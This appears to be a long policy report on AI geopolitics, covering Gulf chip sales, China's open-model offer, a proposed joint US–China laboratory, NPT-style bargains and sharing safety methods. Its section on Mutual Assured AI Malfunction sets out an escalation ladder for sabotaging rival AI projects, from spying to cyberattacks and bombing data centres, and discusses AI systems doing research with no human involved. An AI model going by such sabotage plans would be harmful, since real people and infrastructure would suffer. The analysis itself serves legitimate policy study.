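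The rule is awkward for the Gulf deals because it shows that selling chips to a friendly country can end up helping a rival. But it also makes the sales easier to defend, because it gives Washington a way to check who is renting the chips in Abu Dhabi.

### What China offers instead

China can't match the American supply of chips, so it mainly offers models and cooperation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to use open-source AI and promised to help developing nations build their own abilities. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

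Xi's stated reason is fairness. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

China has practical reasons too. Giving away a finished model costs its developer little, and foreign companies that build on Qwen or DeepSeek become familiar with Chinese technology. Anthropic warned about this spread of Chinese models. China would also benefit if American export controls mattered less.

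A poor country benefits from the offer because nobody can take away a model it has downloaded, whereas an American company can close a customer's account. The country still needs chips to run the model, and the best ones are American. The shared cloud could solve that problem, but whoever ran its servers could cut off a user or look at its data.

China can't screen the users of these models the way the US Commerce Department tries to screen chip buyers, and it gains little control over them. If a country later fell out with China, its military could keep using Qwen for as long as its computers worked.

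### The case for national AI

Fear of being cut off is one of the strongest reasons buyers want AI at home. They have seen American policy change several times in less than two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could have. In May the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally scrapped the rule and required new licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. A ministry planning a data centre that will take years to build can't count on the terms staying the same.

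After the Iranian attacks, companies in the UAE began to consider several smaller data centres instead of one large one, so that a single strike or a cut cable wouldn't shut everything down. Eric Leandri, Aleria's chief executive, says that only about 30 per cent of what his customers do needs sovereign AI, but that this is the most critical part. An army has a particular reason to want sovereign AI, since it can't have its planning software fail in the middle of a war because a foreign supplier disapproves. Leandri sells the systems he recommends, as does Nvidia, which has promoted sovereign AI to governments around the world.

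India is in a harder position than the UAE. It is one of the world's largest users of AI, but it struggles to get advanced technology and the most powerful models. In 2024 its government set aside 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) for computing power, data, training and Indian models. It also prefers flexible national rules to uniform international ones. National rules would leave it freer to choose between American and Chinese technology.

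Most of these systems are only partly sovereign. Aleria's run on Nvidia chips, so the UAE controls the data but not the supply of new hardware. A government can reduce the risk of being cut off by owning its chips and running an open-weight model on them. If the United States then stopped selling chips and China stopped publishing models, the system would still work, though it would fall further behind every year.

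The UAE now wants to supply AI itself. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export. Al Otaiba says the Abu Dhabi campus will be able to serve about half the world's population. A government in Africa or South Asia that bought these services would avoid dealing directly with Washington or Beijing, but it would still depend on American chips and on an Emirati company whose permission to buy them expires in April.

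## The proposal for a joint US–China AI laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that the United States and China run the world's best AI laboratory together and share whatever it builds. This is much more generous than selling chips or renting out computing power, since a country that does either usually keeps its best technology for itself. Goldstein and Salib expect frontier models to have powerful military uses and want both countries to get them at the same time, though their aim isn't to arm China.

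### Why share a laboratory

In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, should run, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. When DeepSeek nearly caught up with American developers in January 2025, Goldstein and Salib saw the closer race as a reason to stop, although many Americans wanted to race harder.

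The comparison is less persuasive for a country that is ahead. Suppose calling off the race leaves both countries as they are. If they are equally likely to win, racing makes each worse off on average when the harm from losing exceeds the benefit from winning. But a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would gain on average unless the harm was at least four times the benefit. The United States, which is four to eight months ahead according to published tests, therefore has less reason than China to accept the proposal, and it has more to give away.

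The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. The country that falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can, so a race could start a war before anyone wins.
2. Disarmament would cost too much. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth.
3. A model is computer code, so copying it costs almost nothing and the owner can still use the original. The leader can bring its rival level at once.
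4. A promise to share isn't credible, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.
5. If a laboratory that both countries control always has the best model, neither has to rely on such a promise.

The second step treats disarmament as all or nothing. Katzke and Futerman want to restrict only superintelligence. This would delay the benefits of stronger models, and some people would die waiting for a cure, but hospitals and factories could keep using the models they have. Goldstein and Salib don't compare their proposed laboratory with such a limit.

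### How it would work

The laboratory would be a merger of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib's example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". The laboratory would have two chief executives, one American and one Chinese. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue.

The joint laboratory would offer the highest pay in the industry to attract the best researchers from both countries. Exchanging ideas would be part of its purpose, whereas companies normally try to stop employees from passing ideas to competitors. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it soon had more compute than anyone else.

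OpenSeek would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split roughly equally the inference compute used to run the finished models, because having the best model is little use to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

American and Chinese scientists already collaborate often. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of research partners for Americans. But most of that work is published, whereas OpenSeek's staff would share secrets that their governments now try to protect.

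The Soviet Union turned down a similar offer when President Kennedy proposed a joint mission to the Moon and asked why the two countries should duplicate so much research and spending. According to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, Nikita Khrushchev refused because he worried that the mission would expose information about Soviet defences. A country that is behind may want its rival's technology but not want the rival to see how far behind it is.

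Washington shows little sign of being willing to make such an offer today. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping access to American models out of talks with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain to ease the AI rivalry "neither realistic nor desirable".

### Whether a country could get ahead anyway

Goldstein and Salib expect secret projects to be hard to hide, because the most powerful models will need enormous data centres. They argue that more efficient training wouldn't change this, since a developer that does well with a small cluster could do far better with a large one. Inspectors could also limit their search to projects that might beat OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib cite the precedent of the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces,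 but acknowledge that its inspections broke down over the war in Ukraine.

These answers are reasonable for the next few years, but a secret project might be harder to find later. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

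OpenSeek could make cheating easier. A country that wanted to get ahead could take the laboratory's latest model and improve it in secret, using far less compute than it would need to train one from scratch. It would also have a good excuse for employing a team to modify the model, since each country is supposed to have its own version. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss this danger.

A company could also overtake OpenSeek without hiding anything. Merging OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in business. Private investors pay for much of American AI, and the US government doesn't control where their money goes. If Google built a better model, the United States would be ahead again. To prevent this, the US government would have to outspend its own industry or restrict it, and restricting it would lose some of the benefits Goldstein and Salib wanted to keep.

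### Dividing the computers

Splitting compute equally would give China much more than a copy of a model would. If America has ten times as much compute as China, as Scott Alexander estimates, dividing all of it equally would cut America's compute by 45 per cent and multiply China's by five and a half. American companies can buy far more new chips, so the split would soon become unequal unless the United States kept handing some over.

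Goldstein and Salib may mean only the laboratory's own computers. But then each country could run extra copies on its other computers, and the United States would still have many more of those computers than China.

Neither article says who would check the split, and both acknowledge that they leave questions unanswered. Many advanced chips can both train models and run them, so to count inference compute, inspectors would need to know about most of a country's other computers and see what the chips were doing. The location of the machines would also be a problem, because Washington could switch off China's half in a crisis if it was in Texas, and Beijing could keep it after the partnership ended if it was in China.

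### Equal models, unequal armies

Goldstein and Salib say that simultaneous access to AI would preserve today's balance of power, but it might not, because the same model can be more useful to one country than the other. China has many industrial robots, so it might be quicker to turn a new drone design into thousands of drones. The United States might get more from software that directs satellites and long-range weapons, if its military could approve the software in time.

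Some discoveries would favor one side even if the countries shared them equally. A better way to find mobile launchers, for example, would be more dangerous for China than for the United States, because China has fewer nuclear weapons to lose.

Nuclear weapons may also make the laboratory less necessary. Rendall and colleagues describe an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, neither country can disarm the other, even with a better model, and much of the case for OpenSeek fails.

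### Whether parity prevents war

In another paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model of why wars start to analyze a possible conflict between people and AI. The same kind of model can test the claim that equality keeps countries at peace.

Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If A would win 70 per cent of the time, it can expect 60 from fighting (70 − 10) and B can expect 20 (30 − 10). Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both than war. If their chances are equal, the range is 40 to 60. Some deal is possible in either case, so countries don't have to be equally strong to stay at peace.

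Bargaining can still fail in two ways:

- **They disagree about who would win.** If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each wants at least 60, and there is only 100 to divide.
- **They can't trust a deal to last.** Suppose B's chance of winning is 50 per cent now but will fall to 20 per cent next year. Next year A will never offer it more than 30. B can expect 40 from fighting now, and A can't bind itself to be generous later.

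OpenSeek would help most with the second problem. If both countries expected to stay level, neither would have a motive for preventive war. This is the best argument for parity, though it rests more on preventing sudden shifts in the balance of power than on equality itself.

The laboratory would do less to stop countries from misjudging each other. Each would know the base model well, but not what the other's military had done with it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing its systems had been hacked. They warn that both sides could go to war expecting to win. When two countries are nearly equal, a small error is enough to make each think it is the stronger.

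Parity might also make a country bolder in smaller conflicts. Cold War strategists called this the stability–instability paradox. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. China's leaders might take more risks over Taiwan if they no longer feared a sudden American advantage in AI. American leaders might be more willing to intervene for the same reason.

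The proposal depends largely on whether each country would accept a tie. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the two are competing because they want different world orders. If so, a shared laboratory would remove some of their fear but would not settle that disagreement. Still, governments sometimes give up a chance of winning to be safer. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

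Parity between two countries would also fail to reassure the others. Russia would face two rivals with the best AI in the world and have no vote in either. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. The United States and China could share OpenSeek's models more widely, but each additional member might leak them or cheat.

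### Whether pooling talent is safe

Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory, OpenSeek, to be more careful, because racing gives countries a reason to spend less on controlling their systems. Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging teams. But OpenSeek would have to stay ahead of every other developer to serve its purpose. If Google or Alibaba came close, its managers would be under pressure to hurry, and could use the world's best researchers and most compute to do so.

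Gan found that developers slow down if all of them publish everything, but OpenSeek would share its work only with its owners. Its rivals would still have something to gain by getting ahead.

The rules for running the laboratory might matter more than the merger. "Equal control" could mean that both governments must approve each larger model, which would let either stop a dangerous one, or that both must approve a pause, which would let either keep the work going.

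A joint laboratory could work on safety alone. Rendall and colleagues think shared safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, and that whichever country first deploys superintelligence would then be more likely to know how to control it. A safety-only laboratory would leave the capability gap mostly as it is, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the gap itself will cause a war. But neither country would have to hand over its best model or half its computers.

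### Threatening sabotage instead

Countries might also keep a balance by threatening to wreck any project that came close to dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country acts when it sees a rival's AI project as an imminent threat, rather than waiting to be attacked.

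A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, most developers have poor security, and the best hardware comes through fragile supply chains. They want governments to make the threats less dangerous by discussing in advance what they would attack and by allowing some inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities.

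They also want countries to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. In effect, each country would help its rival by staying vulnerable. This could conflict with ordinary security, since some defences against thieves also keep out saboteurs. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to strengthen such defences.

#### When to attack

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that the early stages of this have arguably begun. A rival would have to judge from outside when people were no longer contributing to the research.

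Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a country could cross the line in AI research without its rivals noticing, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

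Jason Ross Arnold makes this problem his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that rivals must be able to interrupt the work in time. He argues that recursion might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if recursion proved faster.

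#### Whether the threat would work

A threat usually works by making defiance worse for the target than obedience. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that MAIM does this, because a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that countries will keep racing despite a high risk of catastrophe if they think defeat would be worse.

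Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good reason to expect some delay, but not to expect the rival to give up.

The country making the threat might also be afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project, because the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that covert sabotage could stop working as cyber defences improve. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which are far more likely to start a war.

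Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened country might attack anyway. But they also want governments to be more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that happened, leaders might order attacks they would otherwise think too extreme, including some based on bad intelligence.

#### How the two proposals compare

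| | Joint laboratory | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| How it keeps a balance | Both countries have the best model | Neither country can safely build a dominant one |
| What rivals need to know | Whether a better model exists, and who is using the compute | How close each project is to dominance |
| What happens to a cheat | Goldstein and Salib propose no penalty | Sabotage, which could lead to war |
| Main danger | A cheat starts from the shared model | A country attacks too early, or too late |

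MAIM requires much less trust than a joint laboratory but almost as much information. Under either arrangement, governments have to know how capable their rival's best AI is, and outsiders can't measure this well even for models sold to the public.

OpenSeek has no penalty for a country that breaks its promise to share, and the threat of sabotage could provide one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary countries won't accept limits on AI unless somebody can detect and stop violations, and the same is probably true of a promise to share. The threat would have to apply only to secret projects, since neither country would invest in a laboratory that its partner might bomb.

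A country could also catch up without an agreement by copying a rival's model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap. Theft would be less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. But the thief would get a powerful model without the developer's help in controlling it, and the developer would have a reason to hide its next model better.

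## Trading technology for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a pattern for AI

A country that leads in AI could share part of its technology and ask for restraint in return. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar bargain over nuclear energy in the 1960s. Countries that promised never to build a nuclear bomb would get help with reactors and other peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

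### The nuclear bargain

Under the treaty, whose text the UN's disarmament office publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five had: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The main terms are:

- Nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any other country get the bomb, and the others promise not to build or accept one (Articles I and II).
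- Countries without the bomb let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material (Article III).
- All members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses (Article IV).
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament (Article VI).
- Any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests (Article X).

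The offer of technology came late in the negotiations. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on little more than a ban. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. Stafford and Trager recount that the UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after the superpowers had added guarantees of access to civilian technology. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States ever saw this as a trade, since it was also willing to help some countries that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to win over the countries that had to give something up.

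About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The NPT is probably part of the reason, along with American and Soviet promises to defend their allies. Civilian nuclear assistance may have had the opposite effect, since several studies have found that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue a bomb. One of these studies also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, though some of them may never have wanted one. If these findings are right, a supplier should care a great deal about what it gets in return for its help.

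### A pact that enforces itself

Stafford and Trager turned the bargain into a model of an AI race between two states, in which the leader starts a certain number of discoveries ahead. "Basic AI" is immediately useful in the economy or in defence, while "transformative AI" is a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows how many basic discoveries it will take to reach the breakthrough, but each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being it.

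In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both states. The leader then decides whether to share any of its knowledge with the laggard. A basic discovery is worth twice as much to the leader if the laggard doesn't get it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains and the loser loses in every later round.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps that one and hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and both states go back to acting as rivals.

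Neither side needs a court to enforce the agreement, because each would lose something by cheating. A laggard that broke its promise would lose its supply of tested technology and have to pay to develop its own. If the leader stopped sharing, it would face a rival as close behind as when they signed.

Money is often a weaker form of payment than technology, because the gap then grows with every discovery the leader makes, until the laggard is too far behind to resume the race and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would prefer to resume racing shortly before that point. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying slightly earlier, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first payment. A single large payment wouldn't help, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Stafford and Trager find that regular payments do work in some cases,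 for instance when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a very long time.

### How large the gap can be

A large enough gap prevents a race if basic AI has low value, because a laggard that is far behind will give up or accept a deal. But when basic AI is very valuable, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

Stafford and Trager find that a pact needs a starting gap that is neither too small nor too large, provided that discoveries are frequent enough, each is unlikely enough to be the breakthrough, and the difference between winning and losing is large enough. The pact can hold if the gap is at least *G*′ and at most *G*″, where *G*′ and *G*″ are whole numbers and 1 ≤ *G*′ ≤ *G*″. Otherwise it can't, and both states do research until one makes the breakthrough.

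The laggard refuses the pact if the gap is too small, because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader refuses if the gap is too large, because it will probably win without giving anything away. In one case that Stafford and Trager plot, the pact works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and a race would leave each state 10 worse off through accidents and wasted effort. Sharing technology leaves the leader 20 worse off and the laggard 20 better off. By signing, the leader avoids the accidents and wasted effort of a race, as well as the risk of losing it. The laggard gets the technology and also avoids the accidents and wasted effort, but it gives up its chance of winning.

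| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from signing | Laggard's gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 40% | 40 + 10 − 20 = 30 | 20 + 10 − 40 = −10 |
| 2 discoveries | 20% | 20 + 10 − 20 = 10 | 20 + 10 − 20 = 10 |
| 3 discoveries | 8% | 8 + 10 − 20 = −2 | 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 |

Both states gain only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 30 per cent, which here means a gap of two.

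The example also helps explain why the stakes have to be high. If winning were worth only 20 more than losing, the leader would sign only if the laggard had more than a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a state that is behind doesn't have that.

Nobody knows how many "discoveries" an American lead of four to eight months represents. But the model suggests that help given before a pact can make the pact harder to reach. If Washington sold China enough chips to bring it almost level, Beijing might no longer accept second place, whatever Washington offered in return. Very strict export controls could instead leave Washington with no reason to offer anything. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the American lead is large, whereas in this model a large lead can make the leader unwilling to bargain.

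#### Cheating, and what happens at the end

Stafford and Trager also consider secret cheating. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. In another, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share something on a fixed schedule. A pact is still possible in both versions, but in fewer circumstances. In the second, it can also collapse through bad luck if the leader makes no discoveries for a while and has nothing left to share. Neither version lets both sides cheat in secret, though Washington and Beijing would each worry about the other cheating.

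A bigger problem is that the leader wins even if everyone keeps the pact. In the case where only a gap of two works, the laggard loses four times as much in each round from defeat as the leader gains from victory. The model ends at the breakthrough, so the laggard cannot punish a winner that treats it badly. China would have to trust Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference just when the United States no longer needed to keep it. A joint laboratory would avoid this problem by giving both countries the breakthrough.

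Ukraine's experience won't reassure a country that is considering such a deal. Stafford and Trager list Ukraine among the countries that gave up the bomb partly because of civilian nuclear assistance. In 1994 Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but it has since invaded.

### Money and access to models

Some researchers have proposed smaller bargains, which they call "benefit-sharing". The United States might offer another government money, new medicines, protection against attack or the use of an advanced AI model. In return, that government would limit its own AI development or help stop dangerous models from spreading. In "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition of countries that would regulate AI at home and share its benefits with members to compensate them for regulating it.

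Supporters distinguish benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power between the giver and the receiver. Giving money for hospitals would usually be benefit-sharing, while giving the weights of the best American model would be power-sharing. The line isn't sharp, because enough money also buys power.

Monitored access is the most direct way to share AI without handing it over. The model would stay on American servers, and officials could adjust the offer in several ways:

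- They could offer a model built for one purpose, such as medical research, or a general model one to three generations old.
- They could block dangerous questions, keep records of what users ask, and limit how fast or how widely the model runs.
- They could cut off a government that broke its promises.

This kind of access has much the same weakness as money. A country that can use an American model but can't see how it works doesn't get any closer to building one, so its threat to resume the race becomes less credible over time. The United States could then withdraw access with few consequences for itself. Giving the other country the model's weights would solve this problem, but the United States could no longer punish it for cheating. Access also carries some risk for the United States, because the other government could train its own model on the American model's answers.

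The two sides could build trust by moving in small steps. For example, China might pause its most advanced training runs but keep its laboratories open, so that it could restart the runs if the United States stopped delivering. That would preserve the threat, as the pact in the model requires. Each side could also deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it cheated.

Benefit-sharing could also encourage the racing it is meant to prevent. If governments expect benefits in return for slowing down, they have a reason to speed up first so that they have more to trade.

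#### Who would sign

The NPT is a better pattern for dealing with third countries than for dealing with China. It didn't stop the arms race between the superpowers, whose arsenals kept growing until the late 1980s. It let them and three other countries keep their weapons while everyone else went without. The closest AI equivalent would be for the United States and China to jointly offer technology to countries that agreed not to build their own frontier models.

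The American terms for the United Arab Emirates already resemble part of such a deal, since G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and accepted security conditions to get chips. But those conditions protect American technology and alliances, and don't limit how powerful a model G42 may train.

Competition between suppliers makes a stricter bargain harder to reach. Stafford and Trager point out that controls on the spread of a technology also preserve its value as a reward. A government that can download Qwen or DeepSeek for free has less reason to accept limits in exchange for an American model, although it may still accept some in exchange for chips.

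### India's test of 1974

India used foreign help with peaceful nuclear technology to make a bomb. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS. The United States agreed to provide the heavy water to run it as part of the Atoms for Peace programme, according to the Nuclear Museum. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. CIRUS started up in 1960, and by 1964 India was extracting plutonium from its spent fuel, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made mostly with plutonium from the reactor.

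India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and so claimed to have kept its promise. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the agreement with Canada had few safeguards, and India had insisted on its freedom to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. But American officials had told India in 1970 that they would not count explosives as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium, according to a declassified US Department of State cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*.

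They didn't watch closely enough to see whether India took notice. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an official review which found that the administration had given the Indian programme fairly low priority. India's 1974 nuclear test took Washington by surprise.

India had never joined the NPT, so its nuclear test didn't break the treaty. The test is evidence against giving technology in return for a vague promise and weak inspections. In response, most major suppliers began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and Canada and the United States helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export rules. An opinion article, NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024), credits the group with helping to prevent any further export of plutonium-extraction technology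 to countries without nuclear weapons.

### Why AI is harder to trade

Making a bomb with a civilian reactor requires extracting the plutonium and then building a device. India took ten years to go from extracting plutonium to testing a device. To use a civilian AI model, an army may only have to connect it to different data, so inspectors might have very little time to notice the change.

Stafford and Trager's distinction between basic and transformative AI doesn't remove this difficulty, because basic AI already includes military uses and transformative AI is a later stage of the same research. Every discovery the leader shares could therefore help the laggard's army and bring the laggard closer to the breakthrough. This is why the laggard in the model has to stop its research altogether. The NPT is much less restrictive, since its members can study reactors as much as they like. Stafford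 and Trager suggest that a real AI agreement could also allow related research, but someone would have to decide at what point it became too dangerous.

Suppliers also have less control after they deliver a model than after they deliver a reactor. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) reported that most of India's reactors still needed heavy water, which gave its sellers some leverage. Suppliers have no such leverage once they hand over a model's weights, so a bargain that relied on future deliveries would have to offer chips, online access or new models.

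AI would also be harder to inspect. The Federation of American Scientists says IAEA checks are meant to deter cheating and to reassure other countries that nobody is cheating. Inspectors mainly track nuclear material, and even that isn't foolproof. According to the State Department cable, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. Inspectors could track AI chips too, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

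The leaders' side of the nuclear bargain has also fared badly. More than 50 years after the treaty took effect, the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement, like the two before it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START, which expired that February.

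Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing disputes over all three parts of the bargain, disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, and almost every country belongs to it. But a government asked to limit its AI now in return for American restraint later could cite Article VI as a reason to want the restraint first.

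### Sharing only safety methods

A leader could offer even less and share only methods for making AI safer. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, says that during the Cold War, American scientists told the Soviet Union about ways to prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The best-known American device of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a crew from arming a weapon until their superiors send the code.

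The United States had a selfish reason to share the idea of locking nuclear weapons, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have started a war that killed millions of Americans. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting to control their officers, so sharing the idea didn't require a promise in return or inspections.

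Helping a country such as India or Pakistan in this way would be legally harder today. Both have nuclear weapons, but the NPT doesn't count them as nuclear-weapon states because they tested too late. Article I forbids helping such countries acquire nuclear weapons or control over them, and critics could argue that supplying better locks counts as such help.

#### What to share and what to keep back

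The Foreign Affairs article recommends that the United States and China discuss how to look for dangers without revealing exactly what they find. They could compare ways to organise red teams, the groups that try to get past a model's safeguards. They could also agree on how to run laboratory studies in which people with different levels of training try a biological task with a model's help, using harmless substances in place of dangerous ones. They would keep secret the particular tricks that get past a model's safeguards and the biological knowledge that makes the model dangerous.

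The article treats safeguards similarly. The two countries could discuss filters and other tools that work outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

This is a sensible starting point, though a method's position inside or outside a model doesn't determine whether it would help an army. A better test is whether commanders would want the method even if they didn't care about accidents or misuse.

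| Method | What it helps prevent | What else a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for running laboratory studies safely | Accidents during tests, and missed biological dangers | Little, if the tricks for questioning the model stay secret |
| Filters on questions and answers | Misuse by customers | Better tools for political censorship |
| Protection for model weights | Theft by criminals | Secret projects that are harder for others to discover or disrupt |
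| Training a model to follow instructions reliably | Harmful mistakes | Weapons that commanders trust enough to use |

The last row is the most troublesome. Researchers who worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control, and it was also one of the main reasons chatbots became useful enough to sell. Officials who agreed to share "alignment research" with a rival could give away another technique that makes models more useful as well as easier to control.

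Chinese researchers already know how to test AI models for at least some dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. New testing methods from the United States would be most useful if Chinese companies applied them before releasing a model.

The article offers gene editing as a hopeful example. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the Chinese government punished him and brought its rules closer to those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. But China lost no military advantage by banning experiments on babies, and it may be less willing to adopt a safety rule that delays a useful weapon.

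#### Whether safer systems lead to more risk

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks, and armies could do the same. Suppose an army has 100 autonomous systems, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect two accidents a year. If a new method halves the chance for each system, and the army then expands its fleet to 300 because the systems seem safe, it can expect three.

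Even locks can have this effect, because a government that trusts its locks may be willing to give nuclear weapons to more units or keep them closer to a border. The locks may still be worth having, since the government might have deployed the weapons anyway. In Gan's model of racing AI companies, better safety research led the companies to move faster, but the extra speed cancelled at most about a third of the research's benefit.

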